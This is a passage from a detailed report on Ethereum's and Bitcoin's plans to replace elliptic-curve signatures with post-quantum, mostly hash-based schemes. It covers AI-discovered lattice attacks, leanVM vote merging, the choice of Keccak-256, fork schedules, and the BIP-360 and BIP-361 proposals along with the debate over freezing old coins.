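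The NSA's advisory came out two days after the papers, and Chowdhary writes that Anthropic's disclosure contributed to it. The lattice results alone can't explain the advisory, because they are a reason to hesitate before adopting structured lattices, and the agency urged a faster move to post-quantum standards that include them. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the urgency because the new algorithms are all relatively young. One reason the agency gave was that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, as Sabin (2026) also reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, but that argument doesn't apply to signatures on a blockchain.

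### Would NIST have chosen differently?

EconoTimes reports that Drake thought different schemes might have survived NIST's selection if someone had published the attack earlier. He also thought the attack could damage confidence in the lattice standards even if it never became a working exploit.

Aaronson's recollections offer some support. When NIST made its choices in 2022, he asked people why they didn't accept larger keys in exchange for a less structured problem, and he never got an answer that fully made sense to him. If a quasi-polynomial attack had been known then, his question would have carried much more weight, and NIST might have chosen FrodoKEM, an unstructured encryption candidate that it passed over.

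Drake's counterfactual is less convincing for signatures. NIST judged candidates mainly by how much computation it would take to break the proposed versions, and this attack doesn't make any of them easier to break. HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme over an impractical attack, but that attack had made the full-size versions easier to break. The obvious alternatives to structured lattices also had much larger signatures. NIST would probably still have wanted a compact scheme alongside SLH-DSA, perhaps with a stronger warning or larger minimum sizes.

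### What the papers add to the October forecasts

Drake had argued in October that AI would be especially dangerous to cryptography with rich algebraic structure. The November papers support him better than HAWK did, because they include something like a comparison. Anthropic's models worked on closely related problems with and without this structure, and found a faster attack only on those with it. The review group confirms that the speedup comes from the kind of algebra the standards use. The comparison is weaker if Anthropic put more effort into the structured schemes, which it had reason to do because people use them.

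The papers provide less evidence on whether AI makes structure more of a liability than it already was. Human researchers used hidden structure to break SIKE and weaken BN254, and Aaronson distrusted structured lattices in 2022. AI may have brought forward a discovery that human experts would eventually have made. An earlier discovery would still matter to a network choosing signatures meant to last for decades.

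Buterin's forecast that lattices might "take serious hits" within two years is harder to judge. Less than two months after he wrote, theorists gave up a belief about how hard structured lattice problems are for quantum computers. But the best known attacks on ML-DSA are the same as before, so its security in bits has not changed. His forecast runs until October 2028. An attack that broke ML-DSA-44 with less computation than its designers intended would clearly fulfil it, even if the attack were still too slow to run.

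The lattice papers are weak evidence for Drake's main claim, that a classical break of ECDSA could come before Q-Day. They show that AI models can now find attacks on problems that specialists have studied for years, but a quantum attack that exploits structure need not have a classical counterpart. Shor's algorithm, for example, has not led to a comparable attack on elliptic curves for ordinary computers. The Bochum algorithm is closer to what he warned about, since it runs on ordinary computers and attacks the problem that ECDSA relies on. Within weeks of his post, it disproved the belief that such attacks must take exponential time as curves grow. Owners of bitcoin and ether depend on a narrower belief, that nobody can carry out such an attack at 256 bits, which the published work has not disproved.

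## Ethereum's plan: hashes only

Ethereum's developers plan to replace elliptic curves in the base protocol with hash functions rather than lattices. The change would cover accounts, validators' votes and the checking of data. Most of this plan is older than Justin Drake's October warning. Since the warning, the Ethereum Foundation has come to see AI as a more urgent risk than quantum computers, its researchers have picked a slow but well-studied hash function, and some developers have pressed to finish the work well before the December 2029 target.

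### Three parts and their replacements

| Part of Ethereum | Elliptic-curve tool today | Planned replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | ECDSA | a scheme the owner chooses, with leanSPHINCS as the hash-based option |
| Validators' votes | BLS | leanXMSS, with leanVM to merge the signatures |
| Data | KZG commitments | hash-based commitments, with a new sampling method, leanDA |

The "lean" in both names comes from Lean Ethereum, the Foundation's roadmap for a simpler protocol. leanSPHINCS is named after SPHINCS+, the scheme that NIST standardised as SLH-DSA, and leanXMSS is the variant of XMSS meant for validators.

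The data is mostly for rollups, networks that process payments outside Ethereum and post data to it in large batches called blobs. A KZG commitment treats a blob as a polynomial p and represents it by a single 48-byte point, p(τ)G, where τ is the secret number from the public ceremony. A second 48-byte point proves that a given piece of data lies on p. Senders add enough redundancy that the blob can be rebuilt from any half of the pieces. A node that finds a few random pieces available can therefore be confident that nobody is hiding the rest.

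A Merkle tree can also prove that a piece belongs to a published set, using only hashes. But it can't show that the sender computed the redundant pieces correctly, which KZG does automatically. A hash-based replacement needs an extra proof for this, which is far larger than 48 bytes.

A quantum computer could still recover τ from the ceremony's published points, although the guide *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum* describes the ceremony as secure even against quantum computers, as long as one participant discarded their secret. In the spring, the same guide still listed lattice-based commitments as one of the two leading candidates to replace KZG. In July, according to LCX, Vitalik Buterin said that finding a quantum-safe design for blobs had "become urgent". By November, the Foundation was planning to use hashes for blobs too.

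### Merging 32,000 votes

BLS is the hardest of the three to replace because it lets nodes add votes together. Validator number i has a private key x_i and a public key X_i = x_i·G. To vote, it hashes its choice to a point M on the curve and publishes S_i = x_i·M. Everyone who votes the same way uses the same M, so adding up their signatures gives

S = x_1·M + x_2·M + … = (x_1 + x_2 + …)·M.

A node checks this total with a pairing, a function e of two points for which e(aP, bQ) = e(P, Q)^(ab). The node adds the voters' public keys into one point, X, and tests whether e(G, S) = e(X, M). Both sides equal e(G, M) raised to the sum of the private keys. One 96-byte signature and one test therefore replace thousands of each.

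Nodes can't add hash-based signatures together like this. According to the guide's figures, each leanXMSS signature takes roughly 3,000 bytes, so the 32,000 or so votes in each 12-second slot would total 96 megabytes, and every node would have to download 8 megabytes a second just to follow the votes.

The Foundation's answer is leanVM, a small virtual machine that produces a SNARK showing that all the signatures are valid. It works roughly as follows:

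1. A node with fast hardware collects the votes and runs a program that checks each signature, recording every step of the calculation in a table.
2. It stretches the table with an error-correcting code, so that one false step would make a large share of the checks on the stretched table fail.
3. It hashes the stretched table into a Merkle tree and publishes the root, after which it can't change any entry.
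4. It hashes the root to choose random positions and reveals the entries there. Other nodes check only those entries.

The node can't predict the positions before it has fixed the table, so it has almost no chance of passing with a forged vote. Several machines can each produce a smaller proof for some of the votes, and leanVM can then prove that these proofs are all valid.

The Foundation expects leanVM to compress the signatures by a factor of 250, which would bring 96 megabytes down to about 384 kilobytes. That is manageable but still much larger than today's merged BLS signature, which takes about 4 kilobytes, including one bit per validator to show who voted.

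"Hashes only" is also a slightly inaccurate description of the merging step, because its proofs depend on the mathematics of error-correcting codes as well as on a hash function. Designers have sometimes kept these proofs short by assuming unproved conjectures about the codes, and mathematicians disproved the strongest of those conjectures in 2025. Developers can avoid relying on the conjectures by accepting larger proofs, and they probably should if they expect AI systems to test every assumption.

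Producing the proofs also takes much more computing power than adding points, which any validator's computer can do instantly. EconoTimes' *Ethereum's leanVM Seeks to Bundle Post-Quantum Validator Signatures* (2026) describes a draft under which capable nodes would volunteer to produce them. According to the draft, this work could become concentrated among operators with stronger hardware. If only a few companies could do it, they could delay votes they disliked, and an outage at one of them might slow the whole network.

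leanVM exists as working software, but it isn't finished. More than ten teams that write Ethereum's node software were testing post-quantum components together every week by April. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Foundation Says Ethereum Is Preparing for Post-Quantum and AI Cryptographic Risks* (2026) reports that developers have built WHIR, a method of testing the stretched table, into leanVM, and that the Foundation expects its research to continue beyond 2027.

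### From Poseidon to Keccak-256

Merging votes requires proving every hash involved in checking each vote, so the choice of hash function largely determines how fast the network can merge them. For years the Foundation favoured Poseidon, a hash function designed for such proofs. SNARKs work with additions and multiplications of large numbers, and Poseidon consists almost entirely of these operations. Ordinary hash functions manipulate individual bits, which takes many more arithmetic steps to prove. But Poseidon's algebraic structure might also help an attacker, by the same argument Drake makes about curves and lattices.

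The Foundation was still backing Poseidon in January 2026, when Drake announced a $1 million prize for research to strengthen it, according to The Quantum Insider's *Ethereum Foundation Elevates Post-Quantum Security to Top Strategic Priority* (2026). On 1 August the Foundation paused a bounty for Poseidon collisions that was due to run until January 2029. On 13 August Drake announced that Ethereum's base layer would replace Poseidon with SHA or BLAKE, two families of conventional hash functions. He called this the end of an eight-year, eight-figure rabbit hole, according to *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash* (2026). Nobody had published a practical break of the full function, but researchers had claimed partial collisions and attacks on shortened versions, which the Foundation had been paying them to look for.

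Meanwhile, faster proofs had made Poseidon less necessary. Flock, a paper posted on 29 July, gave benchmarks for one core of an Apple M4 Max processor, according to COIN360.

| Hash function | Operations proved per second on one core |
|---|---|
| BLAKE3 | about 82,000 |
| SHA-256 | about 42,000 |
| Keccak | about 30,000 |

For SHA-256, this was more than nine times faster than an earlier system, Binius64. The Foundation later thanked the Flock team, among others, for the breakthroughs behind its choice of hash function. Conventional hash functions were safer and had become fast enough, which was a good engineering reason for the August decision, independent of any fear of AI.

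On 24 November the Foundation's researchers settled on Keccak-256, which Ethereum already uses for addresses. *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'* (Danga, 2026) reports that they had compared it with Poseidon and its successor Poseidon2, BLAKE3, BLAKE2 and SHA2-256. They wanted the function with the most public cryptanalysis, and a security margin so wide that a break "would require completely new cryptanalysis". BLAKE3 was the fastest of the conventional functions to prove, but they rejected it because fewer cryptographers had studied it and because it mixes its input for only seven rounds. Its designers had reduced the number from ten in BLAKE2s to gain speed. Keccak-256 has 24 rounds, although rounds of different functions aren't directly comparable.

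Ethereum's software already contains both Keccak-256 and SHA2-256, so choosing Keccak saves developers from adding a third general-purpose hash function.

The researchers gave up speed. Danga reports that leanVM can prove more than 500,000 Keccak operations a second on the researchers' target hardware, and that BLAKE3 reaches about 2.2 million on a machine with 16 virtual processors. If the two machines are comparable, the difference is a factor of about four.

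Keccak still seems fast enough, by a rough calculation. Checking a textbook XMSS signature with 67 hash chains takes about 540 hashes, so checking 32,000 votes takes about 17 million. One machine would need 35 seconds, and nine could finish in the four seconds that nodes now have for merging votes. leanXMSS may need fewer hashes than the textbook version, but combining the partial proofs adds work. A small group of powerful machines could manage this, but a validator's home computer couldn't do it alone, which makes the warning about concentration more serious.

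Danga calls the choice a recommendation, while the Foundation calls it a decision in its post. The choice determines what the Foundation's researchers will build, but the network will not adopt it until the independent teams behind the node software include it in a hard fork.

### How an account would switch

Account holders could switch to new signatures before validators do. Developers have scheduled Frame Transactions (Ethereum Improvement Proposal 8141, or EIP-8141) for Hegotá, the upgrade after next. Frame Transactions would let each account supply its own code to check signatures and pay fees.

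Suppose Alice wants to stop using ECDSA. She signs once more with her old key to add code to her account that checks a hash-based signature. Each later transaction has several steps, called frames. One runs her code to check the new signature, another arranges the fee, and the rest make her payments. Her address stays the same, so she doesn't have to move her tokens or loans. If somebody finds a flaw in the new signature scheme, she can switch to another without waiting for a hard fork.

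Her old key would still have ultimate authority over the account, which is the problem López described. Two further proposals would remove that authority. EIP-8298 would let such an account become a full smart-contract account, and EIP-8151 would then block the old key. The block would also apply in the built-in function that contracts call to check ECDSA signatures, so it would protect her tokens too. The Ethereum Foundation supports both proposals, but in September only Frame Transactions and one other feature were confirmed as Hegotá's main items.

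Large signatures would also use more gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for data and computation. At 16 gas per byte, CryptoSlate puts a 65-byte ECDSA signature at about 1,040 gas. At the same rate, a 7,856-byte SLH-DSA-128s signature would use about 126,000 gas, before any charge for checking it. A simple payment uses 21,000 gas today and would use about seven times as much with this signature. A block of 200 million gas, the limit developers plan to try on a test network this month, would hold about 1,360 such payments instead of 9,500.

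Merging would remove most of that cost, because a block could contain one leanVM proof in place of all its payments' signatures. The September roadmap schedules leanSPHINCS transactions for the third upgrade after the coming one, and developers have drafted a proposal for them, EIP-8288. At around 2,000 hashes per SLH-DSA-128s signature, a machine running leanVM at its reported speed could prove about 250 signatures a second, which is enough for Ethereum's current few dozen transactions a second.

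Until merging is available, people who switch early would pay the highest fees. Someone with $10 million in an account would hardly notice the fee, but someone who makes many small payments would have a reason to keep using ECDSA, and that would probably be the right choice unless an attack was close.

### Five forks in three years

Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, contains none of the main post-quantum work. The September roadmap spreads that work over the following five forks. The last four of those have only provisional names, each a letter with an asterisk.

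| Fork | Main post-quantum item | Average months per fork to ship it by December 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Hegotá | Frame Transactions | 36 |
| I* | a register of validators' post-quantum keys | 18 |
| J* | leanSPHINCS transactions, leanDA sampling, a post-quantum "heartbeat" for validators | 12 |
| K* | none in the present order | 9 |
| L* | post-quantum votes, which complete the plan | 7.2 |

The months assume that Glamsterdam ships in December 2026. Developers may swap the main items of K* and L*, which would let them finish in four forks instead of five. The compulsory proofs of each block's calculations, planned for K*, would then come one fork later.

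If they fall behind, J* is the fallback. It would give Ethereum what the Foundation calls minimum viable post-quantum protection, enough to keep the network running through Q-Day "with reduced guarantees". Researchers haven't yet defined how the guarantees would be reduced, but the network would lack full economic finality, the assurance that nobody can reverse a settled block without destroying a large part of the validators' stake. An exchange might therefore have to wait much longer before crediting a large deposit.

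The schedule is demanding by Ethereum's standards. After the Merge of September 2022, when the network gave up mining, the next four upgrades came at intervals of 7, 11, 14 and 7 months. The plan requires five intervals of about seven months in a row, and each upgrade would include more new cryptography than any of those four. Developers would have to write code for one fork while still designing the next two.

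Glamsterdam is already late. The Foundation postponed its launch on the Hoodi test network on 22 October. In November developers delayed it again, because security researchers had found that its new gas charges would make a few existing projects vulnerable. The developers now plan to launch it on Hoodi on 15 December. The two upgrades of 2025 reached the main network five to six weeks after Hoodi, and at that pace Glamsterdam would arrive in late January 2027. This delays the plan by only about a month, and work on Hegotá continued in the meantime. But it shows that even a change in gas prices, which is much simpler than new cryptography, can have effects that nobody notices until testing.

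The Foundation also laid off roughly a fifth of its staff this year, according to LCX. But its September roadmap said the post-quantum forks would need more cryptographers, engineers and security reviewers than any earlier sequence of forks.

### Proposals to finish sooner

The statements made since August differ a great deal in how far they commit anyone.

| Date in 2026 | Statement | Status |
|---|---|---|
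| 13 August | Drake: the base layer will drop Poseidon | a Foundation decision on research |
| 7 September | the Foundation's protocol staff: quantum-resistant by December 2029 | a target they set themselves, with a review in January 2027 |
| 3 November | Drake: post-quantum and post-AI by December 2028 | a hope |
| 11 November | Ethlabs: make this the main security priority of 2027 | a proposal |
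| 23 November | the Foundation: post-quantum and post-AI work comes first | the Foundation's own priority |
| 24 November | Foundation researchers: use Keccak-256 | a choice the network hasn't yet adopted |

Drake stated his hope in Mumbai at Devcon, Ethereum's developer conference. EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s 2029 Quantum Target Is Separate From Drake’s Broader 2028 Hope* (2026) points out that his aim was wider than the Foundation's because it included protection against AI-driven mathematics. With hash functions throughout, the two goals are largely the same, but Drake's date is earlier. Five forks in the two years to December 2028 would mean one every 4.8 months, a shorter interval than any since the Merge. Reaching only J* by then would mean one every eight months, which developers might manage.

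Ethlabs, an Ethereum development group, made a more formal proposal called pqai27. The group argues that defences designed only for quantum computers would cover just part of the risk, according to EconoTimes' *Ethlabs Urges Ethereum to Make Quantum and AI Security a 2027 Priority* (2026). AI could also speed up the search for mathematical attacks, and software weaknesses are a separate danger. Ethlabs wants developers to change the network's plans to make room for safeguards for both accounts and validators.

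Developers disagree about what to delay. Hegotá's other main item is FOCIL, which lets several validators require a block to include particular transactions, so that the firms assembling blocks can't exclude anyone's. The Block's *Ethereum aims for quantum-safe L1 by 2029 as Hegotá upgrade takes form* (2026) reports that the Foundation reviewed 62 proposals for the fork and rated only two, Frame Transactions and FOCIL, as "must-ship". Another candidate for delay is Quick Slots, a plan to add blocks more often than every 12 seconds.

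Quick Slots is the easier one to postpone. Shorter slots leave less time to merge votes, so halving them would require about twice as many machines to produce the proofs in time. This would increase the demands on leanVM while developers were still trying to get it working.

Delaying FOCIL would free engineers who understand validator software and are needed to replace BLS. But FOCIL might be useful in an emergency. If millions of people tried to switch signature schemes at once, they would need some assurance that block builders couldn't ignore their transactions. The Foundation also sees resistance to censorship as one of Ethereum's basic promises, and dropping a feature developers have already agreed on would reopen a long argument. In September, the Foundation compromised by keeping FOCIL and accepting almost no other validator changes in Hegotá unless they directly helped the post-quantum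 work.

The Foundation also has a technical reason not to put validator changes into the first available fork. Account holders can each replace a faulty signature scheme on their own, but validators must all use the same one, and only a hard fork can change it. The Foundation therefore wants to test the whole validator design before installing any of it. That makes sense if the threat is a quantum computer expected in the 2030s. But if an attack might already exist, a partial design in 2028 could be better than a complete one at the end of 2029, as long as flaws in the partial design didn't stop the network.

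### What the October warning changed

The preference for hashes goes back years. The Foundation dates its post-quantum work to 2018 research on merging signatures with STARKs, according to yyctrader's *Ethereum Foundation Launches Post-Quantum Research Hub*. In June 2026, *Exploring the Design Space for a Post-Quantum Public Key Registry* compared the options for validators and found hash-based signatures the strongest. The main drawbacks it listed for lattices were that secure parameters are hard to choose and that the security proofs often use techniques whose validity against quantum computers is uncertain. The leanXMSS plan, the move away from Poseidon and the 2029 target also came before Drake's October post.

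The warning changed the reasons given for the plan more than the plan itself. In *PQAI #0*, the post of 23 November, Kev Wedderburn of the Ethereum Foundation (2026) wrote that AI had recently "emerged as a more urgent risk" than quantum computers. He argued that models had begun to improve on decades-old algorithms, that the mathematics behind cryptography would be no exception, and that cryptography should therefore rest on the most conservative assumptions available. This principle favours Keccak over BLAKE3 and counts against the lattice-based commitments that were still a candidate for blobs in the spring.

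Wedderburn's other reason was that AI models were finding software bugs faster than people could review them, including thousands in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. This is a reason to hurry, because Ethereum's present code is more exposed than it was. It is also a reason for caution, because leanVM and the new signature schemes will be a large body of new code, which attackers will examine with the same models. The Foundation's answer is formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code does what its specification requires. Such a proof can't catch a mistake in the specification, and the shorter schedules may not leave enough time to write the proofs.

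Buterin added pressure on 6 December by warning about the curve behind BLS. He also said developers had reworked the roadmap towards hash-based cryptography (Halvorsen, *Buterin*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Buterin Flags Nation-State Risk to Ethereum Validator Signatures* (2026) notes that the replacement scheme and the deadline for validators were still undecided, so leanXMSS is the Foundation's plan but not yet a rule of the network.

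If Buterin is right about BLS, the register of validators' new keys planned for I* may be the most urgent item, though it is one of the least ambitious. Validators could record their hash-based keys there long before they used them to vote. The register's designers see it as a warm-up for operators to set up their hardware without pressure. Like backup keys for accounts, the new keys would have to be registered before the old signatures were broken. Under the September roadmap, I* comes after Hegotá, and the teams did not expect to start writing Hegotá's code until the end of 2026.

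## Bitcoin's plan: new addresses first, signatures later

Bitcoin has no foundation to set a roadmap or a target date. Its plan for moving away from elliptic curves consists of Bitcoin Improvement Proposals (BIPs), and none of these had taken effect by early December 2026. Anyone can write one, and adoption is voluntary. BIP-360 would give holders a new type of address that hides the public key, and would leave new signatures to a later proposal. BIP-361 would then retire ECDSA and Schnorr signatures over five years. On 3 December nine developers announced that they would draft a signature scheme by the end of January 2027, so the new signatures may now arrive with the addresses.

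### BIP-360 and Taproot's exposed key

Beast, Heilman and Duke (2024), in *BIP 360*, propose an output type called Pay-to-Merkle-Root, or P2MR. It is Taproot with one way of spending removed. A Taproot address contains the point

Q = P + H(P, m)·G,

where P is the owner's public key, H is a hash function and m is the root of a Merkle tree of scripts, which are lists of spending conditions. The owner can spend by signing with the private key for Q. Alternatively, she can reveal one script from the tree, satisfy its conditions and supply the hashes that link it to m.

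Anyone can read Q on the ledger from the moment the coins arrive, and a thief who computes its discrete logarithm can sign for it. A hash-based signature check in one of the scripts would not protect the holder, because the thief could spend the coins without using a script. A P2MR address contains only m, a 256-bit hash, and an attacker sees nothing more until the owner spends. Nobody can sign for the address directly, so every payment from it has to go through a script.

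Older hashed addresses also hide the key, but Beast and colleagues want a new type because the older ones don't support tapscript, the version of Bitcoin's script language that came with Taproot. Tapscript has spare instructions that today's nodes accept without checking anything. Developers can later redefine one of them to check a hash-based signature, for example. A soft fork is enough for this because the change only makes the rules stricter.

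A P2MR payment needs at least 135 bytes of signature data, compared with 66 for the usual Taproot payment. Each tree must also contain at least two scripts. Under a June 2026 revision, anyone could take the coins at an address with only one script, so a badly written wallet could expose its users' coins to theft. The rule is partly meant to encourage holders to add a post-quantum script as the second script once one exists.

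P2MR alone wouldn't let anyone stop using elliptic curves. Its scripts would still check Schnorr signatures, so an owner would reveal a public key with each payment, and a fast enough attacker could steal the coins before the network confirmed the payment. Beast and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the fix to a later proposal. Their 2024 drafts combined the address with several post-quantum signature schemes, but during 2025 they cut the proposal back to a small change that reuses Taproot's tested code. Before Drake's warning, they had already listed a version of his worry, new mathematical attacks on elliptic curves, alongside quantum computers as a danger the address guards against.

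BIP-360 is still a draft, and nobody has set an activation date. Learn Bitcoin's *BIP 360 (Pay-to-Merkle-Root)* lists a version dated 24 July. Developers haven't settled the address format. In August Pieter Wuille, who helped design Taproot, was comparing BIP-360's format, P2MR, with two rivals. P2TRv2 would keep Taproot's cheap direct signature until the network disables elliptic curves, and P2TRH would hash the key.

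### Signatures that fit in a block

The nine developers promise a signature scheme, a way to use it in Bitcoin's script language and at least one new output type in their *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization* (2026). They don't say which family of signature schemes it will come from. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Developers Expect Hash-Based Signature Drafts by January 2027* (2026) reports that it will be hash-based, which fits the direction of most recent work.

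Much of that work comes from Blockstream. Its researchers argued for hash-based signatures on the developers' mailing list in *Hash-Based Signatures for Bitcoin's Post-Quantum Future*, but listed size among their biggest drawbacks.

Blockstream's Jonas Nick designed SHRINCS to reduce signature size. Each SHRINCS key combines a compact stateful scheme with a larger stateless one. A wallet that still has its record of used keys signs with the compact scheme, and a wallet restored from a backup uses the larger one. In Nick's original design of December 2025, the first signature from a key takes 324 bytes, and each later one takes 16 bytes more than the one before. This suits Bitcoin because most wallets use an address once. TFTC, a Bitcoin news site, reported that Nick would present an instruction for checking these signatures at a conference in April. By 1 December he expected a concrete plan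 for a version called SHRINCS+ in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Post-Quantum Proposal Could Arrive in 2027, Blockstream Researcher Says* (2026).

A Bitcoin block could hold about 470 simple payments if each used an SLH-DSA-128s signature at a P2MR address. A block can hold 4 million weight units, with each byte of signature data counting as one unit and every other byte as four. A simple payment spends one coin and creates two, one for the recipient and one for the change. It contains 137 bytes of ordinary data, which count as 548 units. The signature, key, script and hashes add 7,931 bytes at one unit each, so the payment weighs 8,479 units.

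| Address and signature | Weight of one payment | Payments per block | Payments per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taproot, Schnorr | 616 | 6,490 | 10.8 |
| P2MR, Schnorr | 685 | 5,840 | 9.7 |
| P2MR, SHRINCS (first signature from a key) | 947 | 4,220 | 7.0 |
| P2MR, FN-DSA-512 | 2,158 | 1,850 | 3.1 |
| P2MR, ML-DSA-44 | 4,327 | 920 | 1.5 |
| P2MR, SLH-DSA-128s | 8,479 | 470 | 0.8 |

A payment would need nearly 14 times as much space with SLH-DSA as it does with Taproot, so moving everyone to SLH-DSA would cut Bitcoin's capacity by about 93 per cent. SHRINCS would cut it by about a third. That advantage disappears for anyone who loses the record and falls back on the larger scheme, and it shrinks for exchanges that keep signing with the same key.

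Developers could make room by counting less of the signature data toward the limit or by raising the limit. Even under today's limit, blocks full of SLH-DSA payments would add about 200 gigabytes to the ledger each year, and every full node would have to download all of it. *Quantum Threat to Cryptocurrencies* lists the size of signature data among the questions that have divided Bitcoin's users.

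A STARK could instead replace all the signatures in a block with one proof. Ethan Heilman, a co-author of BIP-360, suggested this, and a developer called Remix7531 then benchmarked it by combining many hash-based signature checks, according to the engineering newsletter Bitcoin Optech (2026). Bitcoin's ten-minute blocks would allow far more time to produce the proof than Ethereum's 12-second slots do. But a16z crypto's objection to complicated proof software would apply here too.

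FN-DSA, which is lattice-based, would fit about four times as many payments in a block as SLH-DSA. In May a contributor, Nikita, asked in the mailing-list discussion *PQC* whether lattices were now the most likely candidate. The July attack on HAWK, another lattice scheme, weakened the case for them. LCX's *Bitcoin's quantum plan assumes some algorithms break* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to cut the work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from about 2^64 operations to 2^38. If a similar attack weakened a scheme Bitcoin had already adopted, its users would need years to replace it.

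In February, Heilman (2026) had argued in *Algorithm Agility for Bitcoin to maintain security* that Bitcoin should be able to move from one algorithm to another, because a quantum computer or new mathematics might break the one in use. Wuille was more cautious about adding schemes, and Heilman agreed that adopting a newer one has its own dangers. Because the ledger is shared, those dangers extend beyond the people who choose the new scheme. If thieves broke a scheme that protected a tenth of all bitcoin and sold the coins, they would also hurt holders who had avoided it.

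### BIP-361 and the end of ECDSA

A new signature protects only the people who switch. *BIP 361* (Lopp, Papathanasiou and colleagues, 2026) proposes dates after which the old signatures stop working on their own. It depends on a post-quantum signature BIP that doesn't exist yet, and it has two phases.

Phase A would start 160,000 blocks, or about three years, after activation. From then on, nodes would reject payments to old-style addresses, so holders could still spend from those addresses but only to new ones. Phase B would follow two years later. Besides providing an ECDSA or Schnorr signature, owners would then have to complete a "rescue protocol" by proving they know something that a thief with the private key couldn't compute. For most wallets this could be the seed, as in Vitalik Buterin's emergency plan for Ethereum.

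The rescue protocol softens the original idea considerably. In July 2025, *A Post Quantum Migration Proposal* (Lopp, 2025) warned that people who failed to upgrade would "certainly lose access" to their funds. The current draft warns them of "additional friction". It is uncertain how many people would face only friction, because the rescue protocol is unfinished and its designers don't know how much of the supply it could cover. The standard way of deriving wallet keys from a seed dates from 2012, so most older keys have no seed that their owners could use as proof.

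Lopp and colleagues think no rescue protocol is possible for coins in the oldest format, pay-to-public-key, because the owner knows nothing that a thief couldn't work out from the public key. They support Hourglass, a separate proposal to limit how quickly anyone can spend these coins.

The effect of rationing depends on how much each block can include. About 1.7 million bitcoin are in this format, mostly in lots of 50. If each block could include one lot, thieves could empty them all in about eight months and sell up to 7,200 bitcoin a day, 16 times what miners now produce. If each block could include only one bitcoin, it would take 32 years. Several thieves might also hold the same key and outbid one another for the slot, so miners would collect much of the money as fees. Lopp and colleagues raise this objection themselves, which suggests that they support Hourglass as the least bad choice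 for coins they can't rescue.

### Freezing old coins or letting thieves take them

Researchers usually attribute about 1.1 million of these coins to Satoshi Nakamoto. *Bitcoin faces its biggest crisis yet* (Roberts, 2026) gave a price of about $48,000 per bitcoin on 7 December, which made those 1.1 million coins worth some $53 billion.

The case for freezing the coins is mainly that it would protect other holders. Lopp and colleagues argue that allowing the thefts would reward whoever broke the keys first and lower the price for everyone else. Satoshi once wrote that lost coins make everyone else's worth slightly more. BIP-361 argues that coins recovered by thieves would instead make everyone else's worth less.

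Opponents reply that Bitcoin is valuable because no majority can take a person's coins. *Nine Bitcoin Developers Target January 2027 Deadline For Quantum-Resistant Signatures* (Prior, 2026) reports that Tether and the investment firm Strive reject freezing Satoshi's coins. Michael Saylor, the executive chairman of Strategy, suggested keeping unmoved coins out of circulation permanently, which Cory Klippsten, who runs the brokerage Swan Bitcoin, called "coin confiscation." If users freeze coins once for a good reason, a government may later demand that they do it again for a bad one.

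Once thieves can easily break any visible key, an owner without a seed loses the coins under either policy. The policies differ in their effect on a living owner who still has the key but misses the deadline, and they differ most if nobody ever breaks a key. Phase B would start on a fixed date regardless, so the network might destroy some people's property unnecessarily. A freeze that waited for proof of a break would avoid this, but it might start after the coins had been stolen.

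If Bitcoin's users agree to have nodes reject the old signatures, a thief who computes all of Satoshi's keys still can't spend the coins. Charles Hoskinson, the founder of Cardano, told both sides that no policy could stop a sufficiently advanced quantum computer from taking them, but that is true only if users fail to agree on this change.

*The limitations of cryptographic agility in Bitcoin* (Wuille, 2026) called it inevitable that users would disable elliptic curves if the threat became severe enough, perhaps only after somebody had demonstrated a machine, and perhaps in a version of the ledger that people no longer call Bitcoin. Wuille thought a version that kept accepting insecure signatures would be worthless. His argument is persuasive about the final outcome, but it is little help in predicting the months before it, when the network could split in two and each side could claim to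 be Bitcoin.

### How Bitcoin agrees on a soft fork

A soft fork starts as a Bitcoin Improvement Proposal (BIP). An editor gives the text a number and adds it to a public collection, which doesn't imply approval. Live Bitcoin News' *Your Bitcoin Could Be Frozen. BIP-361 Just Made That Conversation Official* (2026) reported in April that Bitcoin Core contributors had merged BIP-361, but the merge only published the draft. Programmers then write code and argue about it in public. If the objections die down, the maintainers of Bitcoin Core, the main node software, include the change in a release, and people who run nodes decide whether to install it.

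Miners, who add the blocks, signal that they are ready by setting a marker in each block they add. If enough blocks carry the marker within about two weeks, the new rule takes effect after a delay. Support from miners matters because nodes that haven't upgraded will accept blocks that break the new rule. Those nodes would let anybody spend a coin at a P2MR address.

The last two large soft forks took 20 and 46 months from proposal to activation. Wuille presented SegWit, which moved signatures into a separate part of each transaction, in December 2015, and it took effect in August 2017. For months, too few miners signalled support to reach the 95 per cent threshold. Enough did so only after users threatened to reject blocks that didn't signal support, and some opponents left for Bitcoin Cash. Gregory Maxwell proposed Taproot in January 2018, and although hardly anyone opposed it, it didn't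 take effect until November 2021.

The table applies these durations to a draft published at the end of January 2027, on the assumption that BIP-361 activates at the same time as the new signatures.

| Pace | New signatures | Phase A | Phase B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegWit | September 2028 | autumn 2031 | autumn 2033 |
| Taproot | November 2030 | late 2033 | late 2035 |

At SegWit's pace, Bitcoin would have new signatures more than a year before Ethereum's target of December 2029, partly because it has no validator votes or data commitments to replace. Bitcoin would retire its old signatures much later. Lopp and colleagues justify their proposal with an estimate that a capable quantum computer could appear between 2027 and 2030, yet both rows of the table put Phase B in 2033 or later. The blockchainaudits newsletter *Key Risks* cites BIP-360's lead author as expecting full deployment to take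 seven years, which gives a similar date.

Saylor is far more optimistic, claiming that Bitcoin can wait for a quantum threat and then upgrade in 90 days. Ivezic (2026) disputes this in *Michael Saylor's Quantum Claims About Bitcoin, Checked*. Taproot took more than six months to get from the start of signalling to activation, although its code was already finished. Bitcoin has moved faster in an emergency. In August 2010, somebody exploited a bug to create 184 billion bitcoin, and Satoshi released a corrected program within hours. But that fix was a few lines long, everyone wanted it, and the network was tiny. A new signature scheme needs new wallets, new hardware and millions of individual transfers.

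Roberts imagines an emergency council of developers, miners, exchanges and banks that could quickly agree on a soft fork, but concedes that Bitcoin has no acknowledged leaders. Developers can shorten the process by finishing and testing the code early, so that only the decision to adopt it remains.

### What changed after October

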